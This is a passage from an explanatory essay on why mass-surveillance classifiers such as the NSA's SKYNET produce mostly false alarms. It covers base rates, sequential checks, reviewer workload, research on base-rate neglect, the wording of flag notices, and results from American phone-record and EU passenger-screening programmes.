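The better forest put six tasked phones in its top 100, which the analysts described as a 46-fold improvement over chance. They described the earlier forest's result as a sevenfold improvement, but that rests on a single phone, and a random list of 100 would include at least one tasked phone about one time in eight. The better forest's results are far too strong to be luck, so it clearly ranked phones that interested the agency above ordinary ones.

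But being "tasked" is a poor proxy for being a courier. The chance figures imply that about 0.13% of the 55 million selectors, or 70,000, were tasked. If there were 1,000 courier phones and the agency was already watching all of them, they would make up less than 2% of the tasked selectors. The rest would belong to people under surveillance for other reasons, many of whom may also travel a lot.

Part of the rise from 5 to 21 may also come from phones in the training data. The forest trained on phones that the agency took from its own intelligence reports, and the agency had probably tasked some of them. If the analysts left those phones in the full search, the forest would have given them high scores because it had trained on them. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed them.

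The precision of the list could be lower or much higher than 4.2% (21 out of 500). Some or all of the 21 may not have been couriers. If only three were, and none of the other 479 phones belonged to a courier, precision was 0.6%. But the search was meant to find couriers whom nobody was watching yet, and if 200 of the 479 untasked phones belonged to couriers, precision was at least 40%.

The analysts took the 21 tasked selectors as a sign that they were on the right track, though in their closing summary they called the high number only "hopefully indicative" of good performance. To estimate precision, they would have had to investigate a random sample of the 479 phones that nobody was watching.

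## Narrowing the search and checking flags a second time

An agency that can't build a better classifier can still raise its precision by searching a smaller group in which targets are more common, or by checking the flagged people against further evidence. Both methods work well if the evidence they add is unrelated to whatever made innocent people look suspicious, but badly otherwise.

### Searching among the contacts of known suspects

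George Danezis, a computer scientist who specialises in privacy, pointed out that a smaller share of the same classifier's flags are wrong when it searches only people within two contacts of a known suspect, because the base rate is higher among them. This group is everyone who has been in touch with the suspect, and everyone who has been in touch with any of those people.

Suppose 50,000 Pakistani phones are within two contacts of a known suspect, and 500 of them belong to couriers. The base rate in this group is 1%, compared with one in 55,000 in the full scan. The NSA's earlier random forest caught half of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. At those rates, it would flag 250 courier phones and 89 others in this group, so 74% of its flags would be correct. In the full scan, with 1,000 courier phones, only 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

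This assumes that the 0.18% rate still applies. The analysts measured it on random phones, but many of a suspect's contacts live in the same towns as the suspect, travel the same roads and call the same people. If the forest wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise 2,475 false alarms and only 9% of its flags would be correct. At a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, almost three times the rate in the NSA's test, half of its flags would still be correct.

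The NSA's random sample could not have revealed this, just as it could not have revealed a problem with reporters. It would contain about 90 of these 50,000 phones. At a 5% false alarm rate, four or five of them would be wrongly flagged, too few to notice among the 180 or so false alarms in the sample. An agency that plans to search suspects' contacts has to measure the false alarm rate among those contacts.

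Narrowing also loses every target outside the group. If there are 1,000 courier phones in all, the program never scores 500 of them, and it finds 250 couriers instead of 500. By the bell-curve estimates from the previous section, the better forest with a lower threshold could catch 90% of the couriers in the group, or 450, with about 310 false alarms, again assuming that the contacts look like anyone else. That is nearly as many couriers as in the full scan, with a fourteenth of the false alarms. But no threshold can find the 500 couriers outside the group. The NSA's broad scan could reach couriers like these, whom call chaining misses.

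The group also has to stay small. If each phone is in contact with 100 others and their contacts don't overlap, two steps from a single suspect reach about 10,000 phones, and five suspects are enough to fill the group of 50,000. In its second presentation on SKYNET, the NSA suggests looking for travellers "one or two hops" from other suspects or from tasked selectors. About 70,000 selectors were tasked, by the previous section's estimate. One step from all of them could reach seven million phones, and two steps could reach most of the country, which would leave the base rate hardly higher than before. To narrow the search, the agency needs to start from a short list of people it has good reason to suspect.

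Other kinds of knowledge can also narrow a search. In a newspaper column, *Ethics Aside, Is NSA's Spy Tool Efficient?* (Bialik, 2013), the defence analyst Tom Wallace imagined a search in which one flag in 10,000 was correct, using numbers he said he had made up. Knowledge of the region might cut the 10,000 flags to 5,000, and satellite images and a tip from an ally might cut them to 500. The analyst would still have 499 wrong names for each right one, provided that none of the cuts had removed the target.

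### Following leads instead of searching for patterns

Some critics would abandon the pattern search altogether. Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that investigators should start from known suspects and trace their links to other people. They thought searching large datasets for people who fit a statistical profile would flood investigators with false alarms and take time away from real leads.

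Their main evidence came from the attacks of 11 September 2001. By late August, American officials knew that two men linked to al-Qaeda, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had entered the United States. Both had used their real names to get California driving licences, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Several of the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards, so finding one could have led to others. But the FBI treated the search for al-Mihdhar as routine and gave it to one agent, with 30 days to open a case. Jonas and Harper thought a private investigator with access to public records might easily have found both men.

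They also doubted that anyone could train a classifier to find terrorists. Banks learn to detect card fraud from thousands of examples a year, while terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. Even a program that was right about 99% of people would wrongly flag about three million of the 300 million people in the United States. At ten hours per person, investigating them would take about 17,600 working years.

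The 2001 case shows that good leads can be enough and that an agency can waste them, but it isn't evidence that leads are usually more precise than flags. Jonas and Harper chose the case knowing how it ended, and they didn't count equally promising leads that went nowhere. They were rightly suspicious of hindsight when it favoured flags. Soon after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched for people with characteristics that he thought suggested links to terrorism. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper objected that more than 99% of the names were wrong even though the attackers and their methods were already known. The hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the population, which would have been remarkable if Asher had produced the list before the attacks.

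Jonas and Harper thought pattern searches might be useful in one case, if investigators could first narrow them to data with a high incidence of terrorist information, which is close to Danezis's point. Taipale (2007) criticised Jonas and Harper's paper at length in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, and called leads and patterns two ends of a spectrum. He gave the example of someone who shares a frequent-flyer number with a known terrorist. To find that person, a program might have to scan every account for shared numbers and then keep those linked to a suspect.

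That is a fair description of how a computer finds leads, but the method only works for targets who have such links. To make up for the shortage of examples, Taipale proposed looking for more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. A classifier trained on those would find many people who commit fraud or move money for other reasons, so an agency would have to recount its false alarms for the target it cares about. He also claimed that any appreciable "lift" over random selection helps an agency allocate its resources. This claim is too strong when targets are very rare. In the previous section's example, where finding a courier was worth 1,000 hours of an analyst's time, a flag had to multiply the odds by about 55 to justify spending even one hour on a file.

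### A second check on the flagged phones

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, narrowing the search and checking a flag both multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio. Half of the couriers in the example are within two contacts of a suspect, compared with 0.09% of other phones, so being in that group has a likelihood ratio of about 555. An agency that scans every phone and then keeps only the flagged ones in the group gets the same list as if it had scanned only the group.

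Any further evidence can serve as the check, such as whom a phone's owner has paid or what the owner does for a living. Suppose the better forest has flagged 500 couriers' phones and 4,400 others, and the check normally passes 90% of targets and 5% of non-targets. If the check is independent of the forest, it leaves 450 couriers' phones and 220 others. If it relies on the same travel pattern as the forest, it might pass 60% of the false alarms.

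| | Couriers' phones | Other phones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| After an independent check | 450 | 220 | 67% |
| After a check based on the same travel pattern | 450 | 2,640 | 15% |

Either check wrongly clears 50 couriers, which lowers sensitivity from 50% to 45%. The independent check multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 18, compared with 1.5 for the other check.

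In medicine, *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020) likewise finds sequential testing especially useful for rare diseases. An agency that plans a second check can also make the first stage more lenient. *Mining needles in a haystack* describes a program that learns rare classes this way, using one set of rules to find as many targets as possible and another to remove false positives. At the threshold where the better forest catches 75% of couriers, it raises about 53,000 false alarms. The independent check would leave 675 couriers and 2,650 other phones, a precision of 20%. The agency would find 225 more couriers than before, but it would have to check almost eleven times as many phones.

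### When two checks make the same mistake

As with Turing's decibans, an agency can combine the two likelihood ratios only if the results are independent given the person's true status, for both targets and non-targets. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) uses this assumption to extend the textbook calculation to a second test. The results can still be correlated across the whole population, and will be if both tests are any good, because a person flagged by the first test is more likely to be a target and therefore more likely to be flagged by the second.

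A trader who drives between Peshawar and Lahore every week breaks the condition, because the forest flags him for his journeys and a second program that looks for suspicious journeys flags him again for the same reason. In medicine, *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes similar agreement between tests that have a similar biological basis, or that both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Two tests can also disagree more than chance would predict if each detects a different subgroup of patients. A check that looks for calls to known suspects might reject the couriers whom the forest found by their travels.

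A developer who tests the second check on random phones can easily miss errors it shares with the classifier. The check based on travel might pass only 5% of random phones, the same rate as the independent check, because most people don't travel like couriers. To detect shared errors, the developer has to test the check on the classifier's false alarms. Even the eight false alarms in the NSA's test would have been informative. The chance of three or more of them passing is less than 1% if the check passes 5% of false alarms, but about 95% if it passes 60%.

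Repeating the same test is the extreme case. *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020) works out how many positive results in a row a patient needs to reach a chosen predictive value. In terms of odds, the number is

ln(odds wanted ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

rounded up. For a phone that starts with a one-in-55,000 chance of being a courier's, three positive results from a classifier as good as the one in the city example would raise the chance to about 95%. But a program that scores the same records three times gives the same score three times, and the second and third results add nothing. New records from the following month would help a little, though the trader will still be driving to Lahore.

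The same assumption can exaggerate the number of people harmed. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, warned Congress that monthly screening of everyone in the United States could wrongly identify three million people a year at an error rate of 0.1%. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that this treats each month's errors as largely independent. A real classifier would keep flagging many of the same people, so the figure could be up to ten times too high.

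### Using the links between people

Jensen and colleagues also made the strongest technical reply to the false-alarm objection. They argued that critics had imagined a program that judges each person in isolation, answers only yes or no, and runs once. A better program could rank people, use the links between them, and go through the data again. They tested the idea on simulated people:

1. They created 1,000 clusters of five people, which could represent families, social groups or terrorist cells. Each cluster had a 2% chance of consisting entirely of targets, and otherwise contained none.
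2. They gave each person four links to others, such as phone calls. Each link had a 50% chance of staying within the cluster.
3. They drew a first score for each person from a bell curve. The curve for targets was centred 1.5 standard deviations above the curve for everyone else.
4. They computed a second score by averaging each person's first score with the first scores of everyone linked to that person.

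A non-target who gets a high first score by chance will mostly have links to people with ordinary scores, so averaging lowers the score. A target with a low first score probably has links to other targets, whose scores raise the average. The second scores gave a better ROC curve than the first at every threshold. The improvement was larger when more links stayed within the cluster.

Jensen and colleagues reported ROC curves and the areas under them, but not precision. Their base rate was 2%, which is 200 times as high as one in 10,000, a rate they described as above even extremely high estimates of the share of potential terrorists in the United States. The next table gives approximate calculations from their settings, at the threshold that catches half of the targets.

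| Score | False alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Precision at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 6.7% | 13% | 0.07% |
| Second score, half of links within the cluster | about 3% | about 25% | about 0.2% |
| Second score, all links within the cluster | about 0.1% | about 90% | about 5% |
| Second score, no links within the cluster | about 30% | about 3% | about 0.02% |

The method can cut false alarms a great deal, but at the settings Jensen and colleagues used for their main comparison, it only cuts them by half or slightly more. With targets as rare as one in 10,000, nearly every flag would still be wrong. A more accurate first score would help. Jensen and colleagues intended the simulation to illustrate a design rather than to predict how a real system would perform.

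The last row applies to targets who work alone. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their approach would give almost no advantage if targets had no contact with one another. With simple averaging, it would make these targets harder to detect, because the scores of eight ordinary contacts would dilute the target's high score.

They also acknowledged that the simulation assumes independence, meaning that one cluster member's misleading score has no bearing on the others' scores. Real families and colleagues resemble one another, so a classifier may make the same mistake about all of them, and averaging their scores would then confirm it. If the forest flagged Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, because of his reporting trips, it might well give high scores to the camera crew who went with him. A system that raised each person's score because of the others would count the same innocent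 trips several times. Targets who know about the method can also avoid calling one another or create misleading links.

In another version, Jensen and colleagues looked up links only for the 2% of people with the highest first-stage scores, and then for the people linked to them. Accuracy was lower but still moderately high, and the program needed complete records for only about 10% of people. In Pakistan, 10% of the phones would be 5.5 million, though an agency with a more accurate first stage could start from far fewer than 2%.

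Taipale relied on this work and on Ted Senator's 2005 paper, *Multi-stage Classification*. By Taipale's account, Senator's model started with a group in which targets were more common than in the population, classified its members in two stages, and then followed links from confirmed targets to find those it had missed. Taipale reported far fewer false positives and "virtually no false negatives". Following links can recover a missed courier who is in contact with a confirmed one, which is an advantage over simply adding a check. But such results depend on how strongly the model's targets are linked, and Taipale said that only research on real systems could show whether the drawbacks would be acceptable.

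### How many reviewers it would take

Most agencies would use people for the final check. The work this takes is the number of flags multiplied by the hours each one needs. If a reviewer works 1,700 hours a year and recognises every target, then

targets found per reviewer-year = precision × 1,700 ÷ hours per flag

(Reviewers also misjudge flags, so the real yield would be lower.) The table assumes ten hours per flag and 1,000 courier phones in Pakistan.

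| List to review | Flags | Couriers on it | Reviewer-years | Couriers found per reviewer-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forest, full scan | 99,500 | 500 | 585 | 0.9 |
| Better forest, full scan | 4,900 | 500 | 29 | 17 |
| Better forest, then a check on the same travel pattern | 3,090 | 450 | 18 | 25 |
| Better forest, then an independent check | 670 | 450 | 4 | 114 |
| Earlier forest among contacts, 5% false alarm rate | 2,725 | 250 | 16 | 16 |
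| Earlier forest among contacts, 0.18% false alarm rate | 339 | 250 | 2 | 125 |

A team of five could review the list from the independent check in under a year, but would need almost six years to review the full list from the better forest. By then many couriers would have changed phones. The search among contacts has the highest yield per reviewer if its false alarm rate holds, although it finds only a quarter of all couriers.

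These figures leave out the time spent on the intermediate check. If a person also does that check, at an hour per flag, it adds nearly three reviewer-years to the four, and the yield falls from 114 couriers per reviewer-year to about 66. That is still almost four times the yield without the check, so a one-hour check of every flag is worth doing before any ten-hour review.

The evidence reviewers use matters as much as the number of reviewers. The "human in the loop" in the NSA's second presentation would work from travel reports, which are much the same evidence the random forest uses. Reviewers would probably clear more innocent people by spending an hour finding out what a phone's owner does for a living than by spending a day studying the owner's route.

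## How people read a flag, and which wording helps

A reviewer who misreads a flag will misjudge what to do about it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people judge evidence about one case when they also know the base rate. Most people in these experiments gave the base rate far too little weight. Wording has a large effect on how many people answer correctly, and an agency controls the wording of its own flag notices.

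### Engineers, taxis and positive tests

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should have been 5.4 times the first group's, whatever the description. If the first group answered 50%, the second should have answered about 84%. The two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

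These people understood what the base rate meant. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But they ignored the base rate when they read about Dick, an able, well-liked man of 30 whose description was written to give no clue to his job. The median answer in both groups was then 50%.

The taxicab problem is closer to reading a flag. In a city where 85% of taxis are Blue and 15% are Green, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The witness is in effect a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and the chance that the taxi was Green is 41%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports that 147 people had answered essentially this question in three studies. Their median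 and most common answers were both 80%.

Medical training doesn't prevent the mistake. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The correct answer is about 2%. *Did the Doctor make the correct medical diagnosis?* (Fenton) reports that almost half of them said 95%, the average answer was 56%, and only 11 were right. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014) repeated the question with 61 people at a Boston-area hospital, and 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

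The original question didn't give the test's sensitivity, but that doesn't justify an answer of 95%, because a test that missed some ill people would have a precision below 2%. People who answered 95% had probably subtracted the 5% false positive rate from 100%, mistaking the share of healthy people who test positive for the share of positive results that are wrong. The same subtraction would turn the NSA's false alarm rate of 0.008% into a "99.99% accurate match".

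### Do people really ignore base rates?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. In his reading of the literature, people "almost always" use base rates to some degree. They rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual. For example, *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) found that in the engineers and lawyers problem, people who drew the descriptions at random themselves came closer to Bayes' rule than people who had only read that the draw was random.

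Even the original result gives Koehler some support, since the difference between 50% and 55% was too large to be chance. But when targets are rare, a little use of the base rate is not nearly enough. In Turing's decibans, the base rates of the two groups differed by 7.4, while their answers differed by only 0.9, or about 12% of the proper amount. (This treats a group's average answer as one person's, so it is rough.)

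If there are 1,000 courier phones, each phone starts 47 decibans below even odds. A flag from the NSA's better random forest adds 38, leaving the phone 9 below, or about a 10% chance that it belongs to a courier. An analyst who gave the base rate 12% of its proper weight would put the chance above 99.9%, and one who gave it half would still say 96%. Even if Koehler is right that people use base rates, an agency's analysts can still be badly wrong about nearly every flag.

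Koehler's other objection is harder to answer. Kahneman and Tversky gave people the base rate, but outside the laboratory base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. For the phone that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, an analyst could start from all 55 million phones, from those that travel between Peshawar and Lahore, or from those of reporters who meet militants. Each group gives a different probability. The likelihood ratio also has to come from the same group, or the analyst will count the travel twice. Someone who disregards an official base rate may have noticed that it describes the wrong group, in which case an experimenter would be wrong to mark the answer as an error. One reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), called Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes'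 rule as a standard.

People who have to supply the base rate themselves often guess far too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors, asked for the chance of breast cancer before any test in a case where the evidence put it at 0.2%. The median answer was 10%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* also found overestimates among doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This error differs from base-rate neglect because a doctor could make it while applying Bayes' rule perfectly. If a test result multiplies the odds by eight, a doctor who starts from 10% would calculate a 47% chance of cancer, when the correct figure is 1.6%.

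### Counts against percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, suspected that much of the difficulty came from percentages. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, each in more than one form across the group. One problem concerned a woman with a positive mammogram:

- In percentages, the chance of breast cancer is 1%. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive result, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance.
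- In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 have a positive result, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer.

Both versions have the same answer, 7.8%. With counts, the student only has to see that 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. Over all 15 problems, students solved 16% of the percentage versions and 46% of the count versions. An answer counted only if both the number and the written working were right. When the problem gave just the number of positive results and the number of those with cancer, students solved 50%.

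Doctors also did better with counts than with percentages. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research by the same two psychologists in which clinicians were right 10% of the time when given percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that 46% of doctors' answers were right when they were given counts.

Later research found lower scores with either wording. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of such experiments. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite its published results, in which 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many people given counts turned them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder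 calculation. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they worked through 30 problems each and had as much time as they wanted.

The counts also have to preserve the base rate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* includes this condition in its definition of "natural frequencies". Raw counts from the NSA's test would not meet this condition, because couriers were about four times as common in the test as they would be if 1,000 of 55 million phones belonged to couriers.

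### Why people make the mistake

Kahneman and Tversky thought people judge by resemblance. To decide whether someone is an engineer, people ask how well his description fits their picture of one, and that fit doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the room. In another of their experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly young man with a taste for science fiction. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although other students estimated that almost three times as many people studied humanities or education. An analyst who hears that a phone "behaves like a courier's" may also judge it by resemblance.

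Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the witness in the taxicab problem gives no description that could fit a stereotype. Perhaps people there reverse the conditional, taking "80% of Green taxis look Green to the witness" to mean "80% of taxis that look Green are Green". Some of the Salzburg students evidently did this. With percentages, 23% of their answers repeated the sensitivity or came within a few points of it, compared with 12% with counts.

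Bar-Hillel found a case that the reversal doesn't explain. She replaced the witness with a pedestrian who had heard an intercom in the taxi, and told people that 80% of Green taxis and 20% of Blue ones had intercoms. The arithmetic is identical, but the median answer fell to 48%. In another version, one of two motors had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a testing device pointed to the other.

| Evidence about the case | Correct answer | Median answer |
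|---|---|---|
| A witness says the taxi was Green | 41% | 80% |
| The pedestrian heard an intercom | 41% | 48% |
| The device points at the more reliable motor | 41% | 40% |

Bar-Hillel argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant piece override the rest. A witness's report seems more relevant than the share of Blue taxis in the city because it concerns the particular taxi. Evidence about an intercom seems as general as the base rate, so people combine the two. People also use the motors' records, because these seem to be a cause of the latest breakdown. Bar-Hillel (1980), the published article of the same title, adds that information seems more relevant when it concerns a smaller group that includes the case in question.

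In an earlier study that Bar-Hillel cites, Lyon and Slovic asked people whether the base rate, the witness or both were relevant. Half chose the witness alone, even though they had been shown the correct argument for using both. The motor result is less secure, because the median answer ranged from 38% to 75% across five versions of that problem. Making a base rate look like a cause therefore doesn't reliably make people use it. Bar-Hillel acknowledged that she had no systematic theory of what makes information seem relevant.

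Another explanation is that people fail to see nested sets. Correct flags are a subset of all flags, and flagged phones are a subset of all phones, but percentages make this hard to see. "50% of couriers" and "0.008% of other phones" are shares of two groups of very different sizes, and the percentages don't show those sizes. Counts put both groups on the same scale. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage instead argue that counts help because they make the arithmetic simpler and because human minds evolved to learn from events they could count.

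In a second experiment with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that percentages worked no better when they described shares of a group ("1% of women") than when they described one person's chances. This result fits either explanation, since group percentages make the arithmetic no easier and the subsets no clearer. Different explanations may hold for different people, or for the same person on different problems, but counts are the safer wording for a notice under any of them.

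### When the flag comes from a program

Analysts may trust a program more or less than they would trust a witness, but distrust is no substitute for using the base rate. Suppose an analyst who is wary of software treats every "99.99%" as 50%. With 10,000 courier phones, that would be about right, because 53% of the better forest's flags would be correct. With 1,000 it would be five times too high, and with 100 about fifty times too high.

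One of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments suggests that a general warning about accuracy makes people less confident without making them use base rates more. They told some students that people predict correctly from short personality sketches 55% of the time, and told others that the figure was 27%. Average confidence was 70% in the first group and 56% in the second, but the second group's rankings were no closer to the base rates. Similarly, the graduate students who judged Tom W. had little faith in the personality tests behind his description but still relied on it.

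People can also make mistakes when they combine two pieces of evidence. Bar-Hillel told people that two witnesses, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, had both identified a taxi as Green. Of 29 people, 24 averaged the two figures and put the chance that it was Green at 75%. If the witnesses' errors are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios and applying the base rate gives 62%. Averaging ignores the base rate, so its answer is too high here and would be too low if the target were common. An analyst who sees a flag and the result of a second check could make the same mistake in either direction, so the agency should combine the two first and print one result.

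An agency can find out which mistake its analysts make by copying the engineers and lawyers experiment. It would show two groups the same flags and error rates, but tell one to assume 1,000 courier phones and the other 10,000. If the analysts use the base rate properly, the first group should answer about 10% and the second about 53%. If both groups answer 99%, they are neglecting the base rate. If both answer 50%, they are discounting the program and still neglecting the base rate.

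### Rewriting a flag notice

Suppose an office receives a notice that reads "99.99% accurate match: courier". (The wording is invented, not the NSA's.) A better notice, using the figures for the better random forest, might read:

> We expect this program to flag about 4,900 of the 55 million phones it scans. If 1,000 of the 55 million belong to couriers, about 500 of the flagged phones are theirs and 4,400 belong to other people, so about 10 of every 100 flags are correct. We don't know how many courier phones there are. If there are 100, about 1 flag in 100 is correct, and if there are 10,000, about 53 in 100 are. We tested the program on only seven courier phones and 100,000 others, so even if there are exactly 1,000 courier phones, the true figure could be from about 2 to 32 correct flags in 100. It may be even lower for reporters, traders and others who travel as couriers do. This flag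 is meant only for deciding whether to read the file on this phone.

The notice omits the 99.99% figure because readers would probably take it for the chance that the flag is correct, as almost half of the Harvard group did with 95%. It uses counts instead because they raised the share of correct answers in the meta-analysis from 4% to 24%. Most people still get the answer wrong with counts, so the notice also states it, "about 10 of every 100", so that readers don't have to calculate it. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* focuses on precision for a similar reason: patients with a positive result want to know what it means for them.

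Bar-Hillel's work supports giving that answer as a share of flagged phones. An analyst could easily dismiss "one phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier" as a fact about Pakistan, but a share of flagged phones describes the group this phone belongs to. The wording includes the assumed number of couriers because Koehler points out that real base rates are uncertain, and because the 414 family doctors show how far off a reader's own guess might be. An analyst with better information about that number can see which way it would move the result.

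The notice also omits the word "match", which encourages people to judge by resemblance when the program's score already accounts for it. For the same reason, the notice has no photograph or description of the phone's owner. The NSA's slide on Zaidan had both, and the description of Dick shows that even uninformative details can distract people from a base rate. Anything useful about the owner belongs in the file, where a reviewer can assess it as separate evidence.

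The two paragraphs on uncertainty are there because the NSA's test was small and the number of couriers is unknown, not because of these experiments. They are risky because a reader keen to act may remember only the 53. Before using the notice, the agency should show it to some of its analysts and ask each to write down the chance that the phone belongs to a courier. If many write 50% or more, the wording needs more work.

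## What large screening programmes have found

The precision in a flag notice is a forecast, and checking it requires investigating the flagged people and counting how many were targets. Public authorities have released these counts for three large programmes: tips from phone records in the United States, checks on air passengers in the European Union, and live facial recognition in London. About 1% of flags were counted as correct in the phone-record programme and about 99% in the facial recognition programme, but officials counted them by very different standards.

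### Tips from American phone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting data on Americans' calls and emails in bulk, without court warrants, in a programme codenamed Stellar Wind. The NSA sent the FBI tips about suspicious phone numbers, which agents investigated. The internal watchdogs of the agencies involved reviewed the programme in a classified report (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). The government released more of the report in 2015 after the New York Times sued for it.

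In one study, the FBI found that 1.2% of the tips from 2001 to 2005 had contributed significantly to detecting terrorist activity in the United States, according to GantNews. The New York Times reported that a tip met this standard if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a terrorism suspect or develop an informant.

The 1.2% figure therefore differs from precision in two ways. Some tips may have counted as successes because they led to an informant who was not a terrorist. Others may have led to real suspects whom the FBI already knew about, and so made no significant contribution. The true precision could be higher than 1.2%, but it was below one half, because the inspectors general found that most leads had no connection to terrorism (Lincoln Daily News, 2009).

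FBI officials still called the programme useful, but some agents judged it by a much weaker standard. They told the inspectors general that a lead was worth following if it might produce a useful result. Every tip meets that standard before anyone investigates it, so the standard can't distinguish a good programme from a bad one. It also doesn't account for the time spent investigating. If each tip took ten hours, an agent working 1,700 hours a year would find about two significant ones.

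Secrecy made the tips harder to assess. Megalextoria's *Declassified Report Shows Doubts About Value of N.S.A.’s Warrantless Spying*, which reproduces part of the New York Times's article, reports that agents had to scrutinise phone numbers without knowing why the NSA suspected them. An agent in that position can't tell whether a newly discovered call to a suspect is new evidence or the call that prompted the tip.

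Most of the tips came from call chaining, not from a classifier like the one in the courier experiment. Call chaining shows little more than that a phone is linked by calls to a suspect's, so the precision of these tips should be roughly the base rate among suspects' contacts. The example of a search among contacts in Pakistan assumed a base rate of 1%, which seems reasonable given the FBI's figure, although the NSA chose which contacts to pass on and the FBI counted contributions rather than couriers.

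The tips were still far better than numbers picked at random. Jensen and colleagues thought that potential terrorists make up less than one in 10,000 of the population. If that is right, and each successful tip led to a potential terrorist, a tip was at least 120 times as likely as a random number to lead to one.

From 2006 the NSA collected phone records in bulk under court orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined this later programme in 2014 and applied a stricter standard than the FBI had. It looked for cases involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and found none. In one case the programme arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he wasn't planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. The Board saw some value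 in extra leads on the contacts of known suspects, and in evidence that foreign plots had no American connection.

That programme let analysts follow calls up to three steps from a suspect's phone. If each phone had 100 new contacts, as in the Pakistani example, three steps would reach a million phones, nearly all belonging to people with no link to terrorism.

Intelligence officials struggled to name attacks that Stellar Wind had thwarted, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*. This is weak evidence about precision, because a tip can lead to a terrorist who has no attack under way. Nobody knows how many terrorists' phones the NSA missed, so neither review could measure sensitivity.

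### Air passengers in the European Union

EU countries require airlines to send them passenger name records, the details travellers supply when they book, such as names, routes and means of payment. In each country, a Passenger Information Unit runs two kinds of automated check on these records. One compares them with police databases of wanted people and of objects such as stolen passports. The other looks for passengers who fit "pre-determined criteria", which describe how a certain kind of offender tends to travel. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives the example of a passenger who pays cash for a last-minute ticket on a route common in drug trafficking.

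Staff must review every automated match before anyone acts on it. The next table shows how many matches they passed on to the police and other authorities. The German figures come from two answers to questions in parliament, the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). (The Bundesregierung is the federal government.)

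| | Passengers | Automated matches | Passed on after review | Share of matches passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | Varying coverage | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | Varying coverage | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 (0.14%) | 89,982 (0.06%) | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 (0.14%) | 100,406 (0.06%) | 41% |

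The Commission warned that countries do not compile these statistics in a standard way, so the gap between Germany and the EU may partly reflect different counting methods. The German passenger totals also count frequent flyers more than once.

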